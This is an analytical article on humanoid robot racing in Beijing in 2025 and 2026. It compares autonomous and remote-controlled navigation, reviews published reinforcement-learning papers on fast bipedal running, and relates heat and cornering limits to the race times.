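The company also describes a positioning unit in Linglong, a robot from the National and Local Co-built Humanoid Robotics Innovation Center. It gives the unit's error in direction as 0.1 degrees with a baseline of one metre, presumably the distance between two antennas. Few humanoids have room for antennas so far apart. If they were 30 cm apart, the same measurement error would make the direction wrong by about 0.3 degrees. A robot running at 7 metres a second would then drift 4 cm sideways every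 second until the software could correct it using the next reliable position.

Qianxun sells this equipment and used its account of the race to promote its next product. It says the unit copes with vibration and lost signals. This is plausible, because a robot could hardly have run the course with it otherwise, but the company provides no test results and does not report how often robots lost centimetre accuracy or for how long.

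Qianxun may have the data to show how far the robots strayed from their planned routes, and whether the autonomous ones ran straighter than those under remote control. It says that more than 300 robots, apparently including spares, wore its shoulder badges, which transmitted each robot's position, speed, distance and time. But the badges depend on satellites too, so their data would be least reliable where navigation was hardest.

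### Following a surveyed route or perceiving the road

A team could have done much of the navigation work before race day by recording the course as a series of coordinates and choosing a speed for each bend. The robot would then follow that line. The organisers gave each team assistants who helped with mapping and communications (Beijing Municipal Government, 2025). Communications matter because RTK needs a steady supply of corrections.

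Teams could test their maps at the night rehearsal a week before the race. The rehearsal covered route navigation on city roads and park paths, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Race to Start This Weekend! Robot Runners Gear up with Night Training* (2026). Teams could find out where their robots lost the satellite signal and adjust the software or the route. Camera images from that night would have been less useful for a morning race, but satellite coordinates and lidar maps do not depend on daylight.

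Satellite positioning can be enough to guide a robot if nothing gets in its way. Qianxun says that in early 2026 its system helped humanoid robots trace the Olympic rings on snow in Altay, in north-west China, over more than 130,000 autonomous steps. The robots had to follow the route accurately, but open snow has few obstacles to detect.

Other robots made the race course less predictable. Zhou reports that a Tiangong Ultra swerved around a rival in an S-shaped curve within the last 50 metres and finished just ahead of it. This is the best public evidence that an autonomous robot reacted to something that was not on its map, although a single overtaking move is weak evidence of how well it would handle a crowd.

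The robots probably started in qualifying order, so the fastest may have had few others to overtake. Banxing's remote-controlled robot placed 42nd in qualifying, and the starter called it as number 42, according to 新民晚报. It left a few minutes after 7:50, roughly when the 42nd robot would start if the first left at 7:30 and the others followed every 30 seconds.

Another robot at the event had a task that depended more on perception. Li reports that Tutu, a robot guide dog from the Chinese mapping company Amap, led a blind man through a crowd near the finish, avoiding moving obstacles and finding a refreshment stand without a preset route. Tutu has four legs and only had to move at a person's walking pace, which gave its software far more time to react.

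The robots probably followed surveyed routes for most of the course and used perception mainly to correct their position and avoid other robots. A team could test this by moving a barrier after its robot had learned the route, or by turning off the satellite receiver for a kilometre. None of the race accounts describes such a test.

### Who steered in 2025

No finisher in the first race is known to have steered itself. Tiangong Ultra followed a human guide, and the others were probably all remote-controlled. Bloomberg reports that most operators ran beside their robots with joysticks and that some robots were on leashes.

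In the 2025 race, Tiangong Ultra's guide chose the route and could lead the robot around a pothole or a fallen competitor, but the robot adjusted its own speed and direction to follow a signalling device on the guide's back. TechRepublic's *China's Robot Half Marathon Was More Than a Stunt* (2026) therefore exaggerates in describing every 2025 robot as remote-controlled.

| Task | Remote control, both years | Tiangong Ultra, 2025 | Autonomous robots, 2026 |
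|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the route | Operator | Human guide | Robot, usually with a map prepared by its team |
| Avoiding obstacles | Operator | Mostly the guide | Robot |
| Setting speed and direction | Operator | Robot, by following the guide | Robot |
| Keeping balance | Robot | Robot | Robot |
| Changing batteries | Staff | Staff | Staff |

X-Humanoid's technology chief, Tang Jian, described the change differently in GMT8 Press' *The "Humanoid Robot Half Marathon" will be held in April* (2026), saying that robots in 2025 only had to run along the track's two boundary lines, while those in 2026 had to locate themselves, plan a path and avoid obstacles. His description makes the 2025 robots sound more independent than they were, since most had an operator and Tang's own robot had a guide. Tang also said that the 2026 race would use fully autonomous navigation. X-Humanoid's entry did,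 but most teams' entries did not.

Tang also said that X-Humanoid's 2026 robot would use joints developed in-house that performed much better than the previous year's. Better steering therefore accounts for only part of the robot's progress.

A guide on foot, like the one Tiangong Ultra had in 2025, could not have kept up with Lightning. Tiangong Ultra's guide needed to average only 2.2 metres a second, an easy jog. Lightning ran at about 7 metres a second, faster than any person has ever run a half marathon. A robot that fast needs either an operator in a vehicle or its own navigation.

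### How independent the autonomous robots were

The Beijing Municipal Government put the autonomous share at 38 per cent of registered teams. After the race, Zhou and Qianxun both put it at about 40 per cent. With 102 teams, the difference is about two teams and could be due to rounding.

Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of iRobot, doubts that the autonomous category means much. He told Scientific American that the course was "all premapped", and asked how many people and vehicles had supported each robot. He said human runners do not need to know where the track is beforehand. That comparison is a little unfair, because people in a road race follow barriers, signs and each other. But a person could run an unfamiliar course without a map, and the race did not require robots to do so.

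Staff could intervene in four situations, which also limits how much results in the autonomous category can show about navigation. Changing a battery does not help a robot steer, but lifting a fallen robot might if staff also turn it to face along the road. The champion apparently needed such help after hitting a barricade.

The 1.2 coefficient makes the share of autonomous teams a poor measure of how capable the field was. It encouraged teams to enter as autonomous if they thought their navigation had a reasonable chance of working, including some whose robots could not finish. Banxing's robot, for example, had already failed in the qualifying race. The coefficient also gave teams a reason to conceal any steering by hand. There is no evidence that any did, but the organisers have not explained how they checked for radio commands.

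A better measure would be the distance a robot runs between interventions, which developers of self-driving cars often report. Lightning had one battery change, and if staff also lifted it after the crash, it averaged about 10 km per intervention. The judges' logs could provide the same figure for every team, and would be more useful if they separated help with steering from help with batteries.

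The autonomous runs were still an advance despite these limits. Three Lightnings completed all 22 bends at close to 7 metres a second. A robot that gets through each bend safely 97 times in 100 would complete all 22 only about half the time. Zhao Mingguo, who researches automation at Tsinghua University, told Zhou that steering autonomously around such a course was a major test of a robot's agility. Even with a surveyed route, the software has to keep track of the robot's position while the robot shakes, and begin each turn within a fraction of a second.

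Alan Fern of Oregon State University takes a position between these views. He told Scientific American that the robots met the definition of autonomy for this task, which he calls specialised autonomy, and compared them to early self-driving cars that could follow a lane. He thinks a scientifically interesting test would have been for a robot to find its way through an unfamiliar, crowded market without hitting anyone.

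## What published experiments show about learned running

The half-marathon teams have disclosed little about how they trained their running controllers. Researchers have described the same kind of controller in published papers, and some of the researchers used robots from X-Humanoid or Noetix. None of these papers describes its controller as one that ran the half marathon, so they show what the methods can do without establishing how Lightning or Tiangong Ultra ran.

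The closest link to the road race is Beihang University's student entry, which used the Tien Kung-Lab training framework. Two papers tested learned controllers on X-Humanoid's robots for other purposes. *LiPS* (2025) is about simulating robots whose joints combine parallel and series linkages, and *Load-Aware Locomotion Control for Humanoid Robots in Industrial Transportation Tasks* (2026) is about carrying boxes. In both, 4,096 virtual robots trained at a time on a single graphics card, so the basic tools are accessible to a university team.

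### Training a policy to sprint

The fullest public account of a fast-running humanoid is *Push the Limit* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Tsinghua University and Noetix, the company whose robot came second in the 2025 half marathon. The team trained a 1.8 m humanoid with 17 joints that ran 100 m in 14 seconds.

Their training starts with 268 seconds of recordings of people standing, turning on the spot, walking and running. A robot has different proportions from a person, so software converts each recorded pose into joint angles that the robot can reach, a step called retargeting. *Think on your feet* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Noetix paper, describes a simple version that scales the positions of points such as the knees and elbows to the robot's size, then calculates the joint angles that put the robot's knees and elbows there.

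The policy then trains in simulation. Eight graphics cards run 32,768 virtual robots in parallel, and a full training run takes about 15 hours. Each attempt lasts at most 20 seconds. One in five starts from a recorded pose, often in mid-stride, so the policy trains on running before it can reach running speed from a standstill.

Fifty times a second, the policy receives 63 numbers:

- seven for the command: forward speed, sideways speed, turning rate, and four that mark the skill as standing, turning on the spot, walking or running
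- five for the body's rotation and tilt
- 34 for the angles and speeds of the 17 joints
- 17 for the policy's own previous output.

It also keeps the last ten sets of readings, which cover 0.2 seconds. Its output is a target angle for each joint. A much simpler controller converts each target into torque, in the manner of a damped spring:

torque = stiffness × (target angle − actual angle) − damping × joint speed

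The policy never receives the robot's forward speed, which the joint and motion sensors do not measure directly. During training, the simulator provides the speed to a second network, called the critic, which evaluates how well the policy is doing and is not used on the real robot.

### The reward in symbols

At each instant, the virtual robot earns

r = 0.8 × (r_task + r_reg) + 0.2 × r_style

The first term, r_task, rewards running at the commanded speed and in the commanded direction. The second, r_reg, mostly penalizes movements that could damage the robot or make it fall. The third, r_style, rewards moving like the people in the recordings. It comes from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell recorded movement from the robot's, and is higher when the discriminator scores the robot's movement as closer to the recordings.

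The main weights show what the engineers cared about, although the terms have different units and a small weight can still have a large effect.

| What the policy is paid or penalised for | Weight |
|---|---|
| Matching the commanded speed | 5.0 |
| Running in the commanded direction | 3.0 |
| Forward speed, as a bonus | 2.0 |
| Keeping the torso upright | 1.0 |
| Feet closer together than 20 cm | −5.0 |
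| Joints beyond their position or speed limits | −5.0 each |
| Abrupt changes in the joint targets | −0.1 |
| Square of the motor power | −0.005 |

Training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less:

J = expected value of (r₀ + 0.99 r₁ + 0.99² r₂ + …)

Each time step lasts a fiftieth of a second. A reward one second away therefore counts 61 per cent as much as an immediate one, and a reward ten seconds away counts less than 1 per cent. A policy trained like this learns to stay upright and hold its speed for the next few seconds. The training doesn't reward it for limiting heat or saving battery charge for the last kilometre of a race unless the engineers penalise torque or power directly.

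The details of the reward can determine whether a robot learns a skill at all. Huang and colleagues gave each of the four skills its own discriminator. When they used one for all four, the robot could no longer turn on the spot. It rotated at 0.08 radians a second instead of the commanded 0.6 and kept both feet on the ground 97 per cent of the time. The shared discriminator scored standing about as highly as turning, so stepping earned too little extra reward for the policy to learn it.

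### Rising speeds and random physics

The training program raises the commanded speed as the policy improves, a method engineers call a curriculum. In *Push the Limit*, the curriculum stopped at 5.5 metres a second, but the finished policy sustained 6.5 metres a second in simulation, 18 per cent faster than the top speed commanded in training.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPRINT*, used a curriculum to train a running policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid less than 1.4 m tall. When they repeated the training with the full range of speeds from the start, instead of widening it gradually, the top speed in simulation fell from 5.96 to 4.48 metres a second. An untrained policy that has to sprint immediately falls so often that it learns little.

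To prepare the Noetix policy for a real robot, the simulator randomly varied friction, body weight, centre of mass and motor behaviour. It delayed each joint's response by up to 20 milliseconds, during which a robot running at 7 metres a second travels 14 cm. It also pushed the virtual robots and placed them on rough, wavy or sloping ground. The slopes had gradients of 5 to 15 per cent, a range that includes the steepest reported climb of the 2026 half marathon.

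The team ran the policy in a second simulator, Gazebo, and then on the robot without further training. For the 14-second run, the team lightened the robot from 70 to 60 kg. The lighter robot averaged 7.14 metres a second, close to Lightning's average over a distance 211 times as long. The team timed the run from video frames, and if it rounded to the nearest second, the true average could be anywhere from 6.9 to 7.4 metres a second. The 70 kg version ran stably at a commanded speed of 6.5 metres a second, but nobody measured its actual speed.

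A second robot, 1.36 m tall and 40 kg, learned by the same method and took 22 seconds. Its motors were smaller, and both robots reached their torque limits at top speed. On the taller one, the hip and knee joints that drive the stride worked at about 99 per cent of their limits. When the team relaxed those limits in simulation, the robot ran faster, which is good evidence that the motors limited its speed more than the software did.

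A robot at its limits also has little torque left for recovering from a stumble. In simulation, the policy kept a robot running at 5.5 metres a second upright through all 50 backward and all 50 sideways shoves. At 6.5 metres a second, the robot stayed upright after 56 per cent of the backward shoves and 72 per cent of the sideways ones. Slowing a robot slightly in a half marathon may therefore improve its reliability far more than it reduces its speed.

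### Learning to take a bend

Training a robot to run fast around bends is hard because its torso twists left and right with every stride. A conventional reward compares the torso's turning rate with the commanded rate at each instant. Above about 4 metres a second, most of the torso's turning rate comes from this twisting, so the policy loses reward for running normally and responds by slowing down or not turning.

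Huang and colleagues rewarded the direction of travel instead, which changes much more slowly:

r_head = exp(−e ÷ 0.49) − 0.1e, where e = 1 − cos(angle between the direction of travel and the target direction)

A robot that runs in exactly the right direction scores 1.0, one that is 10 degrees off scores 0.97, and one that is 60 degrees off scores 0.31. Torso twisting hardly affects the score because its effects on the direction of travel largely cancel out over a full stride.

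The team trained two policies that differed only in this reward and had each run 15 laps of a circle in Gazebo. Both were told to run at 6.5 metres a second and turn at 20 degrees a second, which gives a circle of radius 18.6 m. The policy with the new reward ran a circle of radius 24.2 m, and the one with the conventional reward 146.7 m. The first would need 38 m of road to get round a right-angle bend, and the second 230 m.

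The better policy leaned more than 13 degrees into the turn, although the reward included a small bonus for an upright torso. In a sharper turn at 5.5 metres a second, the lean exceeded 25 degrees, both in simulation and on the real robot. The turning radii come only from simulation. Even the better policy turned 30 per cent wider than commanded, so in a race the navigation software would have to detect the error and command a tighter turn.

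The way the network handled past readings also affected performance. The robot reached only about 6 metres a second on a straight with a plain network that took in the ten sets of readings as one long list. It reached 6.5 with every network designed to process readings in sequence, but some of these networks handled bends better than others. The robot ran the tightest circles with a small transformer, the type of network that language models use. It needed circles about twice as wide with two older designs, and it fell over with the design from *Think on your feet*.

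In February 2025 Noetix tested how well its policy followed speed commands on a 0.95 m robot in simulation, at up to 0.75 metres a second. Comparing that figure with the 7.14 metres a second of 2026 would exaggerate the gain, because the 2025 test did not measure top speed. Another experiment helps to explain the company's progress. When the researchers retrained the older network design with the new rewards and curriculum, it could run straight at 6.5 metres a second. The new network was therefore needed for fast bends but not for straight-line speed, which the researchers attribute mainly to the rewards and curriculum.

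### From Cassie to the G1

Cassie, a pair of robotic legs with ten motors at Oregon State University, was the fastest bipedal robot over 100 m in 2022. *Optimizing Bipedal Locomotion for The 100m Dash With Comparison to Human Running* (Crowley, Dao and colleagues, 2025) describes the record attempts of 11 May 2022. Cassie fell in two early trials, which the team blamed on operator error, and then completed three, the fastest in 24.37 seconds. The team included Alan Fern, who later commented on the half marathon.

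When commanded to run at 4 metres a second, the simulated robot took between 24.38 and 24.53 seconds over three runs, while the real robot took between 24.37 and 27.38. The team attributed the wider spread mostly to the person steering. At 5 metres a second, the simulated robot finished in about 22 seconds, but the real one could not stay upright. This is an example of the sim-to-real gap, in which a model of the robot that is accurate enough at one speed can be too inaccurate at a slightly higher one.

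Wei and colleagues compared simulation and hardware in the same way on the G1. The table shows their results next to Cassie's. The Cassie speeds are averages over the full 100 m, including the start.

| Robot | Commanded speed | In simulation | On hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassie | 4 m/s | 4.08–4.10 m/s | 3.65–4.10 m/s |
| Cassie | 5 m/s | Over 4.5 m/s | Fell |
| G1 | 4 m/s | 4.00 m/s | 4.06 m/s |
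| G1 | 5 m/s | 5.09 m/s | 5.03 m/s |
| G1 | 6 m/s | 5.96 m/s | 5.91 m/s |

The G1's speed on hardware was within 3 per cent of its simulated speed at every commanded speed from 1 to 6 metres a second. For short runs on a known surface, the gap between simulated and real speed has almost closed. The comparison also covers joint angles and how natural the movement looked, but not how often the robot fell, which matters at least as much for a long race.

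Cassie also provides the best experimental support for long steps. Crowley's team had their software try many combinations of step frequency and time in the air at each speed, and the most efficient gaits near top speed used long, infrequent steps. The team had expected fast running to require quick steps. When a robot steps very often, each foot has so little time on the ground that it must push harder. The motors that move Cassie's hips sideways limited its speed, reaching their maximum torque above about 3 metres a second.

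Stopping was a separate problem. The record rules required Cassie to end the run standing still, and the team used one policy for running and another for standing. When the software switched between them at an arbitrary moment, Cassie stayed up less than 10 per cent of the time. The rate rose to about two in three when the software waited until one foot was at its highest point, and to 100 per cent, over more than 20 trials, when it also commanded a slight backward speed. The robots that collapsed beyond the finish line in 2026 may have lacked a transition of this kind, which is easier to fix than a weak motor.

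### A published system in a real race

*Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (Inami, Sato and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller used in competition. The team, from the Japanese internet company GMO, entered a G1 in three events at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026. The rules allowed no outside control after the start.

| | 100 m | 400 m, first round | 1,500 m |
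|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 13th of 74 | 10th of 44 | 7th of 35 |
| Time | 24.3 s | 1:55.93 | 7:43.89 |
| Average speed | 4.1 m/s | 3.5 m/s | 3.2 m/s |
| Peak temperature of the motor electronics | 123 °C | 106 °C | 119 °C |

The G1 placed seventh in the 1,500 m and was the slowest finisher, but only seven of the 35 entrants finished. It also qualified for the 400 m semifinal, where it fell after about five seconds.

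Heat set the pace in every event. Before the team dealt with it, the G1's protection system shut the motors down after about 50 m, and the robot fell. The engineers fitted plates that carry heat away from the leg motors, added software that lowers the speed above 120 °C, and changed the training reward. The new reward contained a penalty of the form

r_heat = −w × (hip torque)²

where w sets how much the policy should care. Because heat grows with the square of torque, this term discourages a gait that heats the hips, without the simulator having to predict temperatures. The team trained one policy for the 100 m and another for the longer events, with a basic hip penalty five times as heavy in the second.

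In the 100 m, the electronics warmed from 52 to 120 °C in 22 seconds. In the 1,500 m, they took nearly eight minutes to warm from 53 to 119 °C, although the average speed was only about a fifth lower. Running modestly slower evidently slows the warming considerably, but the policies also differed, so speed alone does not explain the difference. The temperature was still at its highest near the end of the 1,500 m. A half marathon is 14 times as long, and to finish one this robot would have to run more slowly or cool itself better.

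The race results also show that a top speed for a G1 means little without the distance over which the robot held it. Wei and colleagues got 5.9 metres a second from a G1. *Chasing Autonomy* (Olkin, Compton and colleagues, 2026) reports speeds of up to 3.3 metres a second and outdoor runs of hundreds of metres, with the robot avoiding obstacles by itself.

GMO's robot steered by following the painted lanes. Its head camera took 15 images a second, and a neural network picked out the lane lines. The team trained the network on 3,000 images that a person recorded while running in 30 outdoor stadiums, and on 300 artificial images of the indoor venue. Running made the camera roll by 2 to 3 degrees, so the software used motion sensors to level each image. It then placed the lane lines on a map of the ground and steered towards a point 6 m ahead.

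The robot also had to estimate how far it had moved between images. The G1's built-in estimator was useless because its speed reading changed sign during every step. It probably still treated a foot that had just left the ground as planted. The team wrote its own estimator, which uses the leg joints while a foot is down and the motion sensors during flight. It measured a 400 m practice lap as 377 m. That was accurate enough to follow a lane the camera could see, but the same percentage error over a half marathon would exceed 1.2 km.

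In the semifinal, the robot ran diagonally out of its lane and fell. The team had noticed that lane detection looked wrong when they switched the robot on, but had no time to fix it. The engineers suspect that a fall in morning practice had bent the camera mount, but they have no recording of the run and could not confirm it.

### Whether a robot should run like a person

The most successful sprint papers use human recordings, but experimental results differ on how much these help a robot. On GMO's G1, policies trained without human motion drove the hip motors to their torque limit in simulation, and adding recordings of two human runners reduced the problem. When Wei and colleagues removed the reward for human-like movement, the simulated top speed rose slightly, from 5.96 to 6.06 metres a second, but the gait became much less natural.

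Robots can also learn to run without recordings. *Chasing Stability* (2025) replaced them with computed trajectories. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GaitSpan*, started from a policy that could already walk. They kept that policy unchanged and ran copies of it to faster rhythms, then trained a second network to blend the results and add corrections:

joint targets = walking action + weighted sum of faster-rhythm actions + correction

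Faster rhythms alone mostly produced hurried walking, so the team added a reward term based on a mass bouncing on a spring. It rewards the policy for letting the leg compress under load and then extending it, for landing without the foot sliding, and for flight phases.

Lin's team applied the method to five versions of three robots, the G1 and two Booster models. With the rhythms but not the bouncing reward, the Booster T1 followed speed commands well but achieved little flight, while the bouncing reward without the rhythms produced plenty of flight but poor speed control beyond the practised range. Only the combination produced both good speed control and plenty of flight. Simply continuing to train the walking policy at higher speeds led to growing speed errors and hardly any flight. Over most of the speed range, the finished policies also used less energy than one trained on human motion.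 However, the paper gives 2.2 metres a second, the pace of the 2025 winner, as an example of the upper end of that range, so the result may not hold for sprinting. The method also depends on starting with a good walking policy.

Tien Kung Omni, the small X-Humanoid sprinter, developed a gait that its engineers did not plan. It won a 400 m final at the 2026 Games with its hands raised near its face, its body tilted forward and its hips swinging from side to side. Han Gang told Global Times that the team had designed the gait around a human arm swing, but the robot gradually settled into the raised-arm posture in simulated training because that posture earned more reward.

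Han says that swinging the arms quickly loads the shoulder joints so heavily that they would heat up and use too much energy for the robot to last 400 m. The mechanics support him, because if the upper arm and forearm have the same length and weight, folding the elbow completely reduces the torque needed to swing the arm to a quarter, and the heat from that torque to a sixteenth. Omni's elbows were not folded that far, and holding the arms up also takes some torque, so the real saving was smaller. X-Humanoid has not published a comparison of the two gaits on the same robot, which would show how much the posture helped.

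Human recordings give the policy a good starting point, a gait that works for a body of roughly human shape, but a robot with weak shoulders or light arms may do better with a different gait. Huang and colleagues observed this at the upper end of their speed range, where they had no suitable recordings of people and the simulated robot began to crouch and swing its arms wildly.

### Heat, wear and 21 kilometres

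In these experiments, unlike in a road race, researchers can change one thing and keep the rest the same. The two cornering policies had the same robot, network and training, so the sixfold difference in turning radius must come from the reward or from chance in training.

The drawback of this control is that the tests are short and often simulated. GMO's longest race was 1,500 m, and Crowley and colleagues say an earlier Cassie controller ran 5 km at a moderate speed. Training attempts are even shorter. The Noetix policy learned to run in 20-second attempts, and Lightning's winning run lasted about 150 times as long as one of these.

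Some effects of a long race are easy to include in training. Randomly varying friction and body weight prepares a policy for worn soles or a different battery, as long as the changes stay within the range it practised. Heat is harder to include. Inami and colleagues made their simulated motors lose between 17 and 39 per cent of their torque as they warmed up, which is more than they should lose from hot magnets weakening. But they assumed these figures instead of measuring them, and made the motors heat up within seconds so that the effect would fit into a 40-second attempt.

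The published experiments also leave out changing surfaces. The Noetix policy trained on mildly rough terrain and gentle slopes, and it had no camera or other way to see the ground. It could react to a manhole cover or a kerb only after stepping on it. This hardly mattered in the 100 m runs, which took place on an athletics track.

The shove test suggests why these omissions could be serious. At 6.5 metres a second, the Noetix robot failed to recover from many shoves because its motors had no torque to spare, even at full strength. Hot motors deliver less torque late in a half marathon, so a robot that keeps its pace has even less available to recover from hitting a pothole. A team could measure the effect by running the shove test with cold motors and repeating it after an hour of running.

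## Whether other robot races show the same improvement

At the World Humanoid Robot Games, robots raced over 100, 400 and 1,500 m on a smooth indoor track at Beijing's National Speed Skating Oval in August 2025 and again in August 2026. The 2026 winners ran 2.3 to 2.8 times as fast as the 2025 winners, compared with 3.19 times as fast in the half marathon.

| Distance | 2025 winner | Time | 2026 winner | Time | Speed ratio |
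|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | Tiangong Ultra (X-Humanoid), autonomous | 21.50 s, after a coefficient | Tiangong Ultra (X-Humanoid), autonomous | 8.64 s | 2.5 |
| 400 m | H1 (Unitree), probably remote control | 1:28.03 | Tiangong Ultra (X-Humanoid), autonomous | 38.15 s | 2.3 |
| 1,500 m | H1 (Unitree), remote control | 6:34.40 | Tiangong Ultra (X-Humanoid), autonomous | 2:21.64 | 2.8 |
| Half marathon | Tiangong Ultra (X-Humanoid), followed a guide | 2:40:42 | Lightning (Honor), autonomous | 50:26 | 3.2 |

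The track times come from Global Times' *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (2026). *Can humanoid robots move beyond the games?* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives Lightning's 1,500 m time as 2:30.22. That beat the human record of 3:26, but 每日经济新闻's *2分21秒63 天卓队夺得人形机器人1500米冠军* (2026) lists it as only the third-best time of the race.

Tiangong Ultra's 21.50 seconds in 2025 is a ranked time. Yu (2025) explains in *Humanoid Robots Sprint in Beijing* that the organisers multiplied autonomous robots' times by 0.8 and left remote-controlled robots' times unchanged. Huanqiu reports that a remote-controlled H1 crossed the line first, in 22.08 seconds. Tiangong Ultra's actual running time must therefore have been longer than that, and dividing 21.50 by 0.8 gives about 26.9 seconds.

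The 100 m ratio depends on which of these times is the baseline. It is 2.6 between the fastest robot in the 2025 final and the fastest in 2026, and 3.1 between the 2025 and 2026 Tiangong Ultras. An H1 ran the distance in nearly 20 seconds in the 2025 semi-finals, and using that time would lower the ratio to 2.3.

### Whether the gain grows with distance

Robots improved by a factor of 2.78 over 1,500 m, compared with 3.19 in the half marathon. On the logarithmic scale used earlier for X-Humanoid's share, the 1,500 m gain is 88 per cent as large as the half marathon's. Better cooling, fewer battery changes and fewer falls could easily account for the road race's extra factor of 1.15.

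Comparing speeds within one year gives another measure of endurance. The 2025 half-marathon winner averaged 58 per cent of the speed of that summer's 1,500 m winner. In 2026 the figure was 66 per cent. For the human world records it is 84 per cent, so robots still slow down much more than people over long distances. The half marathon came four months before the Games in both years, so the timing shouldn't bias the comparison much. But the robots differed, and two pairs of races are too few to establish a trend.

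X-Humanoid's robot, by contrast, improved more over 100 m than in the half marathon, becoming 3.1 times as fast compared with 2.14 times. Its gain over 1,500 m was probably larger than both. Tiangong Ultra finished second over 1,500 m in 2025, between two H1s, according to 北京日报's *春晚扭秧歌机器人在机器人运动会上夺得1500米冠军,王兴兴回应第二名没用遥控器* (2025). The winner took 6:34, and Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports a time of 7:10 that probably belongs to the third-placed H1. If the 0.8 coefficient also applied in this race, Tiangong Ultra's actual running time was between 8:13 and 8:58, and the 2026 robot was 3.5 to 3.8 times as fast.

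Heat may have held X-Humanoid's robot back on the road in April 2026, or its engineers may have made most of their progress between April and August. Either way, the gain extended beyond events where heat and batteries matter most. Improved cooling and battery changes alone would hardly have cut 18 seconds from a 100 m time.

### Why 1,500 m is still a short race

The 2026 winner averaged 10.5 metres a second over 400 m and 10.6 over 1,500 m. Robots spend a larger share of the shorter race accelerating, so their running speed after the start was probably slightly lower over 1,500 m, by perhaps 3 per cent if they accelerated at 3 metres per second squared. In 2025 the average speed fell by 16 per cent from 400 m to 1,500 m, and between the human records it falls by 22 per cent.

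This does not mean that robots have overcome heat. A 2 kg motor like those discussed earlier absorbs about 72,000 joules as it warms by 80 °C. Over 2 minutes 22 seconds, it can produce about 510 watts more heat than it sheds. Over Lightning's 50-minute half marathon, the surplus can be only 24 watts. A large robot could run 1,500 m largely by letting its motors warm up, but in a half marathon it must shed nearly all the heat as it runs. The motor electronics are lighter and warm up sooner, as they did on GMO's G1.

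A 1,500 m race also requires less energy from the battery than a half marathon, but more power. At a cost of transport of 1.0, a 62 kg robot would use about 250 Wh in the race, less than a third of an 864 Wh battery. But at the winner's speed it would draw 6.4 kW, three times the 2.1 kW estimated earlier for a more efficient robot at half-marathon pace. Guo Yijie, who leads Tiangong Ultra's development, told The Beijing News that this year's races required a power supply that could discharge very quickly, and more reliable control and power boards.

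Bends probably limited the robots more than heat did. Lightning reached a peak of 14.5 metres a second in a 100 m test run of 9.32 seconds, according to Reuters (2026). The fastest Lightning in the 400 m final averaged only 10.1 metres a second, and the one that came third over 1,500 m averaged 10.0. The bends are the same at both distances, but if heat or battery charge had been the main limit, the robots should have been clearly slower over 1,500 m.

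Tang Jian of X-Humanoid likewise told Yicai that a robot can be flung outwards in a bend if the control software handles it badly, and that his team had spent a lot of time on this. On the bends of a standard outdoor track, a robot running at 10.5 metres a second has to lean about 17 degrees. Han Gang says in 刘 (2026), *从“害羞狂奔”到1500米耐力赛，机器人一天多次刷新人类纪录*, that a robot may hold a steep lean on the first lap but lose some stability after three or four laps, as its joints warm up. He recommends a compromise between speed and temperature over 1,500 m.

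### Honor and X-Humanoid change places

Lightning ran the half marathon 49 per cent faster than Tiangong Ultra in April, but Tiangong Ultra beat Lightning at every distance on the track in August.

| Race in 2026 | Best Tiangong Ultra | Best known Lightning | Faster robot, by speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half marathon, April, autonomous | about 1:15:00 | 50:26 | Lightning, by 49% |
| 100 m, before the final | 8.86 s | 8.94 s | Tiangong Ultra, by 1% |
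| 400 m final | 38.15 s | 39.45 s | Tiangong Ultra, by 3% |
| 1,500 m final | 2:21.64 | 2:30.22 | Tiangong Ultra, by 6% |

The 400 m final was the most direct contest. The only Tiangong Ultra in the race won, and three Lightnings followed in 39.45, 39.66 and 40.08 seconds, according to Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026). Sun and colleagues describe the winner tripping over a rival lying on the track, but this more likely happened in a heat, because all three rivals in the final finished within two seconds of the winner.

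Tiangong Ultras took gold and silver in the 100 m final, according to Xinhua's *Programmed to win, built to push the limits* (2026). The Fenghuo Shandian team took bronze, according to 新华网's *8秒64，机器人“百米飞人赛”实现突破* (2026). The team's 1,500 m time is the same one that Sun and colleagues attribute to Lightning, so its 100 m robot was probably a Lightning too.

Guo said in Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026) that Tiangong Ultra accelerated more slowly than Lightning in the 100 m but had a higher top speed, so it caught up in the second half. Scientific American's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive* reports that the two had raced at the opening ceremony, with times of 9.39 and 9.47 seconds.

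Honor's Lightning fell further behind X-Humanoid's robot as the distance grew, from 1 per cent over 100 m to 6 per cent over 1,500 m. This counts against the idea that the designs differed mainly in endurance, with X-Humanoid building a sprinter and Honor a distance runner, because the gap should then have narrowed. There is some support for that idea, since Du Xiaodi told 李 and colleagues that Lightning's liquid cooling let it run at a steady pace with no time limit, which helps very little in a nine-second race. Better cornering by X-Humanoid's robot fits the widening gap, because the 100 m is straight.

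According to 刘, X-Humanoid had also upgraded Tiangong Ultra's joint motors, layout and cooling since the previous year, and had made its body lighter and more streamlined. Streamlining matters more in the 100 m than in the half marathon, because air resistance at the 100 m winner's average speed is nearly three times what it is at Lightning's half-marathon pace. X-Humanoid has not dated the upgrades, so some may already have been on the robot in April.

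The half marathon on 18 April 2027 could settle the question if both companies enter. In 2026 Lightning's half-marathon speed was 70 per cent of its 1,500 m speed, and Tiangong Ultra's was 44 per cent. If Tiangong Ultra kept up 70 per cent of its August speed, it would finish in about 47 or 48 minutes. A time much closer to 1 hour 15 minutes would mean it still cannot shed heat fast enough on a long run, or something else fails over that distance.

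Unitree's H1s won the 400 and 1,500 m in 2025, but the company won no medal at either distance in 2026. Five days before the 2026 Games, it released a video of a new robot running at up to 12.66 metres a second (Yicai, *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump*, 2026). In such a video, the robot only has to reach that speed for a moment, and the company can choose which attempt to publish.

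### From a bonus for autonomy to a requirement

The 0.8 coefficient used in 2025 favored autonomous robots slightly more than the half marathon's 1.2 did. A remote-controlled robot had to finish in less than 80% of an autonomous robot's time to beat it, compared with about 83% in the half marathon. Unitree still chose remote control for the 1,500 m. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, told reporters that the H1 could run without remote control, but that the team wanted speed.

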